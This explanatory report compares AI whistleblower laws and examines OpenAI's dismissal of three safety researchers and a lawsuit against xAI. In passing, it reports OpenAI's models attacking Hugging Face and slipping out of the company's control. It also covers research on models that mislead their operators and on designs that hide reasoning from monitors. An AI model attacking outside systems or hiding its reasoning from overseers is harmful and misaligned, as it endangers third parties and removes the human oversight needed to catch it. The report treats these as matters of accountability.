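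SB 53 protects employees best when their employer has made a clear promise and broken it. An employee who reports that a developer violated its framework doesn't need to meet the threshold of 50 casualties, so Luskin's conclusion that the law's definitions make it "all but unusable" seems too strong. The law is weaker when a developer never promised to guard against a danger, because employees then have to rely on the vague definition of a covered employee and the high threshold for catastrophic risk.

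### What happens after a report

When an employee calls the Attorney General's hotline, existing law requires officials to keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential during their initial review, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. LawAI writes that the outside channels have no confidentiality requirement, and Luskin has a similar concern, but this isn't quite right for the hotline. Confidentiality is less assured after the initial review, because the hotline's rules let the Attorney General pass reports from covered employees to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risk to trade secrets and security.

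If the report shows that a large developer violated the transparency act, the Attorney General can sue the company for up to $1 million per violation. But he may have no clear power to act on a report that shows only a danger. LawAI doubts that he has a mandate to step in when nobody has broken the law, and says that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The company could therefore carry on as before, even if the report was accurate and fully protected.

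The public may learn very little in either case. Starting in 2027, the Attorney General must send the governor and legislature a yearly report on what covered employees have disclosed, but the information will be anonymized and combined. Readers might learn that several people had warned about untested models, but not which company or tests were involved.

Someone who wants the public to know the details still has to take the legal risk of telling a journalist, as the anonymous signatories of the right to warn letter would have had to. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that in November 2026, a panel appointed by Newsom recommended extending the whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, and requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. None of the recommendations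 CalMatters lists would protect employees who go to the press. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom has since drafted AI safety legislation that he wants lawmakers to pass within 30 days, before he leaves office.

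## Federal, European and other state rules for AI whistleblowers

A bill before the US Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would close several gaps in SB 53. It would cover contractors and former staff, and let employees report a danger without estimating whether it might kill 50 people. The European Union already protects people who report breaches of its AI Act, in some cases when they go to the press. New York relies on an older whistleblower law that applies to every industry.

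### What the federal bill would protect

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025. The bill covers any current or former employee or independent contractor, whether or not their job involves safety. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays a person for work, so it could apply to a hospital or bank that uses AI as well as to AI developers.

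The bill protects reports about two things:

- **An AI security vulnerability** is a security lapse that could let someone acquire "emerging" AI technology by theft or other means. Emerging technology is anything that matches or exceeds the state of the art at the time. An engineer who found the weights of the company's newest model on a poorly protected server could report it before anyone stole them.
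- **An AI violation** is either a breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The bill protects a person who turns out to be wrong, as long as their belief was reasonable. Whistleblowers can report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, they can report to a supervisor or to someone they reasonably believe can deal with the problem. The bill doesn't protect reports to journalists.

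The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) considers the bill's protection for reports of danger its most important feature. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. According to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have interpreted the phrase for decades without requiring a catastrophe.

The extra words about the company's response could weaken this protection. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the company's inadequate response to it. Suppose an engineer discovers in the morning that a model gives detailed help with a pathogen, and tells a federal agency that afternoon. Her employer could argue that it hadn't yet had time to respond. She would need only a reasonable belief on each point, which is easier than proving both, but the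 wording still gives the company an extra defense. Gitau and colleagues would delete the extra words.

### Remedies, waivers and arbitration

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the secretary made no final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The burden of proof would shift from the employee to the company, as it does under SB 53.

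An employee who wins would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees, which is much more than SB 53 expressly offers.

The bill allows a lawsuit up to six years after the retaliation or three years after the employee learns the key facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. Gitau and colleagues take the deadline to be the later of the first two dates. But the bill also applies the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law to the initial complaint, and that law gives people only 90 days to file. Unless Congress clarifies the text, a dismissed engineer who relied on the six-year limit could lose her claim by missing the 90-day deadline.

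No contract or company policy could waive these rights, and no agreement could require arbitration before an employee seeks relief. OpenAI's old exit release, in which departing employees gave up retaliation claims, would not have blocked a claim under the bill. More cases could reach open court and discovery than under SB 53, which permits arbitration agreements. But a non-disparagement clause could still bind someone who publicly criticized the company.

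The bill offers no financial reward for reporting. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that Congress typically creates rewards when it sets broad standards for an industry, which it has not done for AI. An employee of an AI company can still seek an SEC award, but only for reporting securities violations.

### Proposals to widen the bill

In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues proposed three changes. The first would forbid companies from imposing silencing agreements, as Rule 21F-17(a) does for reports to the SEC. Under the current bill, an employee could defeat such an agreement in court, but may not know that when deciding whether to speak, or may fear the cost of going to court. They cite a March report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which found that sweeping NDAs discourage reports even when unenforceable.

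They would also protect people whom AI companies don't pay. Academics and volunteer testers often depend on access that a developer can withdraw if they find something embarrassing. Gitau and colleagues describe a related problem for professional evaluators, who may work for a separate organization that tests a model under an unpaid partnership. The bill might stop that organization from firing an evaluator for reporting the developer, but it wouldn't clearly stop the developer from cutting off the evaluator's access. Gitau and colleagues suggest covering anyone to whom a company gives access to a nonpublic system under a written agreement.

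The third proposal is a sentence stating that taking back equity counts as retaliation. Suppose an engineer earning $300,000 a year is out of work for a year before she wins her case. Double back pay would give her $600,000 plus interest. If the company had also cancelled $2 million in equity, roughly what Kokotajlo risked, she would still be far worse off unless she recovered that too. A judge might order the company to restore the equity, or might decide that the value of private-company shares is too speculative.

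Gitau and colleagues propose stronger penalties, with fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. They would also have courts presume retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, and would protect people who go public after other channels have failed or when the danger is serious and imminent.

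### Objections and the stalled vote

Much of the published criticism comes from people who want a stronger bill. On Lawfare's podcast episode *A Right to Warn*, Charlie Bullock of LawAI said he could see no major giveaway to industry in the bill and that "at most" it doesn't go far enough. Companies have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets, and OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* says legislators must weigh that interest against the value of disclosure. Trade secrets are less of a concern here because the bill, like SB 53, doesn't protect leaks to the press.

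Opponents could more plausibly object to the bill's breadth. Senator Rand Paul raised a similar objection in September 2026 to a bill that would have required an emergency shutdown switch in advanced AI models. He asked whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyzes drug prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Grassley's bill also reaches well beyond AI developers, but it is much easier to comply with, since employers mainly have to refrain from punishing whistleblowers.

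Twenty-two groups have urged Senator Bill Cassidy, whose committee has jurisdiction over the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, to support the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote. Any senator can block such a request, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*.

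The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), which doesn't say who objected. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. The shutdown bill was presumably one of them, and Grassley's may have been the other.

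In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had already offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defense bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also praised the amendment for covering contractors, although Grassley's original bill covers them too.

If neither version passes before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Their new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and whose plans include federal AI whistleblower protections, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). President Trump could still veto a bill.

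### How European law protects reports about AI

The EU adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019, before it had an AI law. A directive sets requirements that member states must meet through their own laws, so the details vary by country. Starting on August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to people who report breaches of the act.

The directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including current and former employees, job applicants, contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers and people working for suppliers. They need reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach. That is easier for an AI safety employee to show in Europe than under US federal law, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and keep them secure. An employee can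 report a developer that skipped this work without proving that the model is dangerous.

They can report within the company or go straight to an authority, which normally has three months to tell them what it has done. They may go public if a report to an authority brings no appropriate action in time. They may also go public if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public is in imminent or obvious danger, or that reporting to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or achieve little.

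If someone is punished at work after making a report, the employer must prove that it had other, justified reasons. A confidentiality agreement doesn't make the person liable if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The directive also bars companies from using contracts, including arbitration agreements, to waive these rights. It doesn't require governments to pay rewards.

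In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool. People with a professional connection to a model's developer can submit information in any official EU language and attach documents. They can stay anonymous while using a secure inbox to read updates and answer the office's questions, such as what a test result means.

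The tool opened more than eight months before the directive applied to the AI Act. Anyone who used it before then had to rely mainly on anonymity, or on the directive's protection if they reported a breach of another EU law it already covered. Even now, the directive may do little to protect staff in San Francisco. They could send the AI Office evidence about a model sold in Europe, but if their employer dismissed them in California, an American court would not necessarily apply European employment protections.

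### New York, Illinois and Utah

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower section. Employees can use section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers current and former employees and many individual contractors. It protects people who tell a supervisor or public body about a suspected violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Employees must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent danger or likely destruction of evidence. A safety tester who reports a danger that breaks no law may therefore have better protection in New York than in California, even though California has whistleblower rules specific to AI.

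Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, may have its own whistleblower section, but this is unconfirmed. Since January 2025, the state's general Whistleblower Act has covered employees' good-faith reports of substantial and specific dangers to employees or the public, as well as violations of law. Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of violations and describe New York as the exception, but Illinois seems to be another.

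Utah nearly added a whistleblower protection specific to AI. HB 286 would have given whistleblowers a right to sue and required large developers to publish safety plans. In February 2026, the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### Whether Congress could displace SB 53's protections

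Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to challenge state AI laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that many critics questioned the order's legal basis. A federal statute would threaten the states' rules much more.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. For three years, it would block state laws on how companies build AI models, but leave in place rules on how people use AI and general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. They have since split the draft into separate bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the bill on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, would require safety plans, incident reports and outside review. Trahan's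 office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be federalized.

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers, according to Broadband Breakfast. Retaliation isn't on that list, so SB 53's ban on punishing whistleblowers would probably survive. SB 53's requirement for an anonymous internal channel is at more risk of being preempted, because a company could argue that the channel is a form of risk reporting. Trahan's November summary says the bill would let more protective state laws stand, but judges give more weight to a statute's text than to a sponsor's summary.

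The June draft carries a similar risk. SB 53's whistleblower sections apply specifically to frontier developers, so they may not count as general laws, and a company could claim that they regulate model development. Obernolte doesn't appear to want insiders left without protection, since he also sponsors the House version of Grassley's bill and the draft included its own whistleblower protections.

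Preemption could still weaken SB 53's whistleblower protections indirectly. If Congress displaced California's transparency act, reports that a developer had violated it would be much less useful, and covered employees would have to show a catastrophic danger, which is harder. Section 1102.5, California's older whistleblower law, would partly make up for this because it also covers violations of federal law. An engineer could use it to report that a developer had broken the new federal rules, but not to report a danger those rules allowed.

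### The laws compared

| Law | People covered | Conduct covered | Permitted recipients | Remedies | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security lapses involving state-of-the-art AI; AI-related breaches of federal law; failure to respond to a specific danger | Managers, colleagues who can act, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees | None |
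| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the transparency act | Managers, covered colleagues who can act, the Attorney General, federal authorities | Court orders and legal fees; damages uncertain | None |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, former workers, contractors, applicants, volunteers, shareholders and others | Breaches of the AI Act | The company and authorities; the public under certain conditions | Interim relief and compensation under national law | None required |
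| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees; many individual contractors | Breaches of law; specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees, possible punitive damages | None |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Breaches of law; specific danger to employees or the public | Supervisors, company leaders and government bodies | Reinstatement, back pay, damages, legal fees | None |

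## Dismissals and retaliation suits at AI developers

Whistleblower laws help a dismissed employee only if the employee can prove why the company dismissed them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and said they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say they were doing their jobs. Neither side has published a document that settles why OpenAI dismissed them, but a lawsuit might produce one.

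### How an employee proves retaliation

The employee has to show that they made a protected disclosure, that the employer dismissed or otherwise punished them, and that the disclosure led to the punishment.

The causal link is usually the hardest part of a retaliation claim to prove, because managers seldom write down that they are firing someone for complaining. Employees mostly rely on indirect evidence. They might show that the dismissal came soon after the report, that the manager who made the decision knew about the report, or that colleagues who broke the same rule kept their jobs.

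The employer then gives its own reason, which the employee may argue is a pretext, or a cover for the real one. Changes in the company's explanation can help show this. Under the traditional approach in federal employment cases, set out by the Supreme Court in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), the employer only has to offer a lawful reason, and the employee has to prove that it is a pretext.

California law is more favorable to employees. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the state's supreme court held that employees suing under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code don't have to prove pretext. As under SB 53, they need only show that retaliation contributed to the dismissal, and the employer must then prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

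### What the three researchers were working on

Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on keeping AI models' reasoning visible. OpenAI's reasoning models, introduced in late 2024, write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can read these steps to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper arguing that the industry should preserve researchers' ability to do this, and Wang was a co-author.

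A Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what followed. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies discussed new designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an OpenAI Slack channel that included Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist.

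By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorized him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

Korbak also dealt with Greenblatt through METR, an outside evaluator. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, the company let METR conduct a limited inquiry and named Korbak to the team working with it. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property.

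On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused," although he also worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Eight days later, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI how technical changes to Astra called "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" would affect oversight, and why the company had released a model that it acknowledged would be harder to monitor. The suspected leak therefore concerned a trade secret that was also a matter of public safety.

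### The investigation and the dismissals

Within weeks of the article, OpenAI started looking for the source. Its security team questioned several employees, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with him. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed the three in simultaneous meetings. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to October 1, the day the Journal broke the news.

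The three say they were given different explanations. In a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduced, Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him his dismissal was about how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property.

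Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. According to Financial Express, she wrote that the company had given her this access for recruiting and that the IT department had not removed it when she asked. She said the executive's messages were mixed in with her own on her phone, and that she opened a sensitive one by mistake and told the executive immediately.

On October 8, the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied being The Information's source and said they had contacted outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite," according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to tell staff clearly how they may work with outside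 safety groups.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day. They wrote that the investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns, and declined to say more because they generally keep employment matters private. OpenAI later referred to a "pattern of misconduct," according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, again without giving details. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

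### Which facts are agreed

| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI dismiss them after an internal investigation? | Yes | Yes | Agreed |
| Did they use Signal for work with outsiders? | Yes, without approval | Korbak says he did, and calls disappearing messages a basic security practice | Korbak's use is agreed; the rule he allegedly broke is not public |
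| Did they mishandle sensitive information? | Yes | No | No public document identifies the information |
| Did OpenAI know about and permit their outside contacts? | They acted "outside established company procedures" | Yes, including board members and executives | None of the relevant messages is public |
| Did one of them leak to The Information? | Its public statements don't accuse them of this | No, and Greenblatt denies it too | None |
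| Did their safety concerns contribute to the dismissals? | No | Korbak and Balesni have said so | Indirect evidence only |

Balesni has been less certain about OpenAI's motive than the table suggests. He first wrote that the company had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). After the Journal published its investigation, he wrote that part of him hoped it had just been "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep." If so, the dismissals were unfair but not necessarily retaliatory.

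### Why outsiders can't judge the charge

A message to Greenblatt could have been either a breach of confidence or part of the safety work OpenAI had assigned to the researchers. The answer depends on what the message contained, who had approved the conversation and what the rules were that day. The researchers said in their letter that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so the rules may have been unclear.

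OpenAI also can't easily publish its evidence. If one of the messages did contain a secret about a model's design, publishing it would reveal the secret. The blogger thezvi, who is generally skeptical of OpenAI's account, accepts that the company may have legal, ethical and practical reasons to stay quiet. But a company with no good evidence could give the same reasons. Girish Sastry, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that the company "throws around vague explanations" and waits for people to forget.

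The disappearing messages are weak evidence for either side. Someone leaking secrets would want to use them, but so would a careful researcher at a company that hackers and foreign governments want to break into. Using them may also have hurt the researchers, who can no longer produce the deleted chats to prove that they contained no secrets.

A lawyer for Wang would probably focus on the email. She says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing it, but the spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with "the access itself." OpenAI could have changed its story, which would suggest pretext, or it could have objected to what it thought she did with the email. Wang says she shared it with nobody.

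### How SB 53 would apply

None of the three appears to have sued. SB 53 would be an obvious law to sue under, since OpenAI is a large frontier developer and the law had been in force for nine months.

Korbak, Balesni and Wang would first have to show that they were covered employees. Korbak helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI lost control of its models, and both he and Balesni worked on detecting when a model misleads the people running it. That work seems close to what the law describes. Public accounts also describe Wang as a safety researcher, but give less detail about her duties.

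The recipients of their warnings may be a bigger problem. SB 53 protects reports to managers, certain colleagues, the Attorney General and federal authorities. Balesni's talks with a senior executive could qualify, and so could his Slack post if it reached someone with authority over him. Messages to METR or Greenblatt would not qualify, because SB 53 doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak only because of what he told METR, SB 53 might not help him even if every message was about safety.

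The pending federal bill and the New York and Illinois whistleblower laws don't list outside evaluators either. OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless promised to let them work inside their companies. This will be useful only if staff talk to the evaluators, and Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to do so.

The researchers would also need reasonable cause to believe that they had reported a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the transparency act. Balesni has said publicly that AI is more than 10% likely to kill all humans, which is grave but not specific. A proposal that the whole industry avoid certain designs might look to a court like a policy argument. Telling a manager, with evidence, that Astra could evade OpenAI's monitoring would fit the law much better. Thezvi describes Korbak as one of the louder voices at OpenAI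 on Astra's safety problems, so Korbak may have made a report like that.

To argue causation, the researchers could point out that they had argued with OpenAI for months and that it gave them no written reasons for their dismissal. OpenAI could answer that it had tolerated their criticism throughout and acted only after a suspected leak. The investigators also questioned other employees. If any of them had messaged outsiders on Signal and kept their jobs, OpenAI would have to explain why it treated them differently.

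If the researchers got that far, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed each of them anyway. It would probably have to show the court the policies and messages it has refused to make public. The allegations against Wang are different, so her case could end differently.

### Official inquiries

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said in response to the first report, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," according to Common Dreams. On October 29, 20 House Democrats, including Casar, wrote to Altman. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers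 who share safety information.

The lawmakers requested answers by November 13 but had no power to compel them. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and its committees could then subpoena the same records.

California's Attorney General already has that power. He opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI was questioning the researchers around the same time, but no public evidence connects the two investigations. The state's November lawsuit is about the attack. In his complaint, the Attorney General accuses OpenAI of stonewalling, while a company spokesperson said it had engaged constructively with him.

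Korbak would be a useful witness in that case, since he was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. The state could question him under oath, and a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI would not by itself excuse him from answering. A company that dismisses an employee can therefore face a well-informed witness who no longer depends on it for a salary.

### Three other dismissals

In April 2024, OpenAI also fired a safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal. He claims that the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI dismissed him for taking concerns about its security to the board. Thezvi finds this credible, and notes that OpenAI told Aschenbrenner what he had supposedly done wrong, which made the company look worse. That may be why OpenAI said less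 in 2026.

Aschenbrenner doesn't appear to have sued. SB 53 did not yet exist, and section 1102.5 would have protected his warning only if he had reasonable cause to think the weak security broke a law.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues write that the company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure had nothing to do with her objections. They think it would be nearly impossible to prove retaliation. That may be too pessimistic, since a court could examine when the complaint against her arose and who investigated it. But she would probably have to rely on older laws, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover most dangers to children from a consumer product. She doesn't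 appear to have filed a public lawsuit.

*Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, by the employment law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw, describes a lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI. Kim joined in 2024 and later led work on research tools for developing the chatbot Grok. He alleges that he repeatedly warned managers that Grok lacked adequate safeguards against discrimination, misinformation and help with weapons. He says that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, days before he was due to present his safety findings to its leaders, and that he lost equity as a result.

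Kim sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in Santa Clara County Superior Court on June 9, 2026. He wants compensation, punitive damages and a declaration that the companies broke the law. The firm's article gives only his side and reports no ruling. The timing he describes is suspicious, but xAI might have decided to dismiss him before anyone scheduled the presentation.

Kim can't use SB 53, which took effect more than three months after his dismissal. The law firm writes that section 1102.5 also covers reports of a threat to public health or safety, but the section's text is narrower and generally requires reasonable cause to suspect a violation of law. Kim might meet this requirement more easily for discrimination, which many statutes forbid, than for a chatbot's answers about weapons.

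### How a dismissal can open a company's files

Kim's case shows how an employee can sue over safety when other people may not be able to. Someone who only fears that Grok might help a terrorist probably lacks standing, but Kim has lost his job and, he says, his equity. He can also make his claim plausible by describing from memory the warnings he gave.

If the case reaches discovery, his lawyers can ask for the findings he planned to present and managers' messages about them. They can take sworn testimony from the people who dismissed him. They can also ask for the test results behind his warnings about weapons, because those would help show that his concerns were reasonable.

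In a similar suit, the three OpenAI researchers could obtain the file on the leak investigation and executives' messages about them from before the investigation began. They might also obtain the company's internal assessments of how well it can monitor Astra. They could get these records before any catastrophe, but not quickly, since Kim took about nine months just to file.

### What can keep the files closed

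Many employees agree to private arbitration when they take a job, and SB 53, unlike the pending federal bill, lets companies enforce those agreements. An arbitrator can order a company to hand over documents, but usually allows less discovery than a court, and the public can't attend the hearings.

Even in court, the judge will allow discovery only on the issues in dispute. Because an employee needs to prove only a reasonable belief, the company can argue that only what the employee knew at the time matters, and that test results they never saw are irrelevant. The company could also concede that the employee's concern was reasonable. The only remaining dispute would then be why it dismissed them, and most of its safety records would no longer be open to discovery.

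Documents that the two sides exchange in discovery normally stay private unless someone files them in court or uses them at trial, and even then a judge can seal trade secrets. In a dispute over a model's design, like the one at OpenAI, the judge would probably seal a lot of material.

The employee can also settle. An engineer with a 40% chance of winning $2 million has a claim worth about $800,000 on average. If the company expects embarrassing documents to cost it $20 million in lost business, it can offer her several times that amount and still lose less than if the documents came out. The more the files would reveal about safety, the more the company should be willing to pay to keep them private. She may also need the money to support a family while she has no salary.

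## How often insider reports prove right in other industries

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often insiders' allegations turn out to be right. Such a figure would help when a company denies an employee's allegation and keeps its files private, as OpenAI did with the three researchers. Studies of whistleblowers in finance, healthcare and workplace safety suggest that insiders expose a lot of real misconduct, and that when reporting becomes safer or better paid, most of the extra reports aren't baseless. But each study covers only some of the reports people make, and often only the successful ones.

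### What 30 well-known cases can show

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) aims to help governments design an office to receive reports about AI. Beri and Baker drew the 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. For each case, they spent 90 to 180 minutes filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work. Where the sources were unclear, they gave a range, counting all unclear cases as a no for the low figure and as a yes for the high one.

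At least 87% of the 30 whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, but at least a third appeared to hold a grudge, and 27% had a financial incentive. All 30 had made successful reports, so a whistleblower with a grudge can still be right.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organization, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and 43% to 57% damaged their careers. Only 13% sought anonymity. The share is probably higher among whistleblowers in general, because people who stay anonymous are less likely to become famous.

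Beri and Baker acknowledge that they included only successful cases. Wikipedia does not list people who sent a mistaken complaint to their compliance office and then dropped it. The 30 cases can therefore show what successful whistleblowers went through, but not how many others were wrong.

### How much fraud employees expose

Another approach starts with the misconduct and works back to the person who revealed it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States from 1996 to 2004. They kept only large American companies and removed the weaker suits, including those that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. That left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first revealed the alleged fraud.

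The company itself exposed the wrongdoing in about 30% of cases, often after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152 cases, more than any other group. Industry regulators and the media each accounted for 13%, auditors for about 10% and the SEC for 7%.

The 17% credited to employees may be too low. Dyck and colleagues credited only whoever started the process, so they didn't count the Enron whistleblower Sherron Watkins, because the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal had started it before her. If an employee secretly tipped off a journalist, they would probably have credited the media. But the 17% measures how much employees contribute, not how accurate their reports are. An employee who made a false accusation would rarely appear in the data, because the researchers had already removed the weak lawsuits.

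Employees' information also seems to help once the authorities are involved. *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015) examined 1,133 US enforcement actions from 1978 to 2012, 145 of which involved a whistleblower. Penalties against companies were $77 million higher on average when there was a whistleblower, and prison sentences for employees were about 21 months longer, after adjusting for the company's size, the seriousness of the violation and whether the company cooperated.

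People may be more willing to report the worst frauds, though, and statistical adjustments can only partly correct for that. The evidence on speed is mixed. In the working paper, enforcement took about 10 months longer with a whistleblower. The published version, *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, emphasizes that regulators began proceedings sooner. Both could be true if whistleblowers give officials an early start and more to investigate. The study doesn't cover allegations that led to no enforcement, so it can't show how often allegations are wrong.

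### What happens when more people report

A better test is whether officials find more violations after something leads more people to report. If most of the extra reports were false, officials would find few additional violations.

*The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2020) examines workplace safety complaints after large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. After benefits rose, employees filed more complaints, and the regulator found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations. This suggests that fear of retaliation had kept some employees from filing valid complaints.

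Legal protection alone may not have the same effect. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened protections for employees who report fraud at listed companies. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 18% of frauds before the law and 13% afterward. Their sample is small and other rules changed around the same time, so the law probably didn't cause the drop, but there is no sign that it helped.

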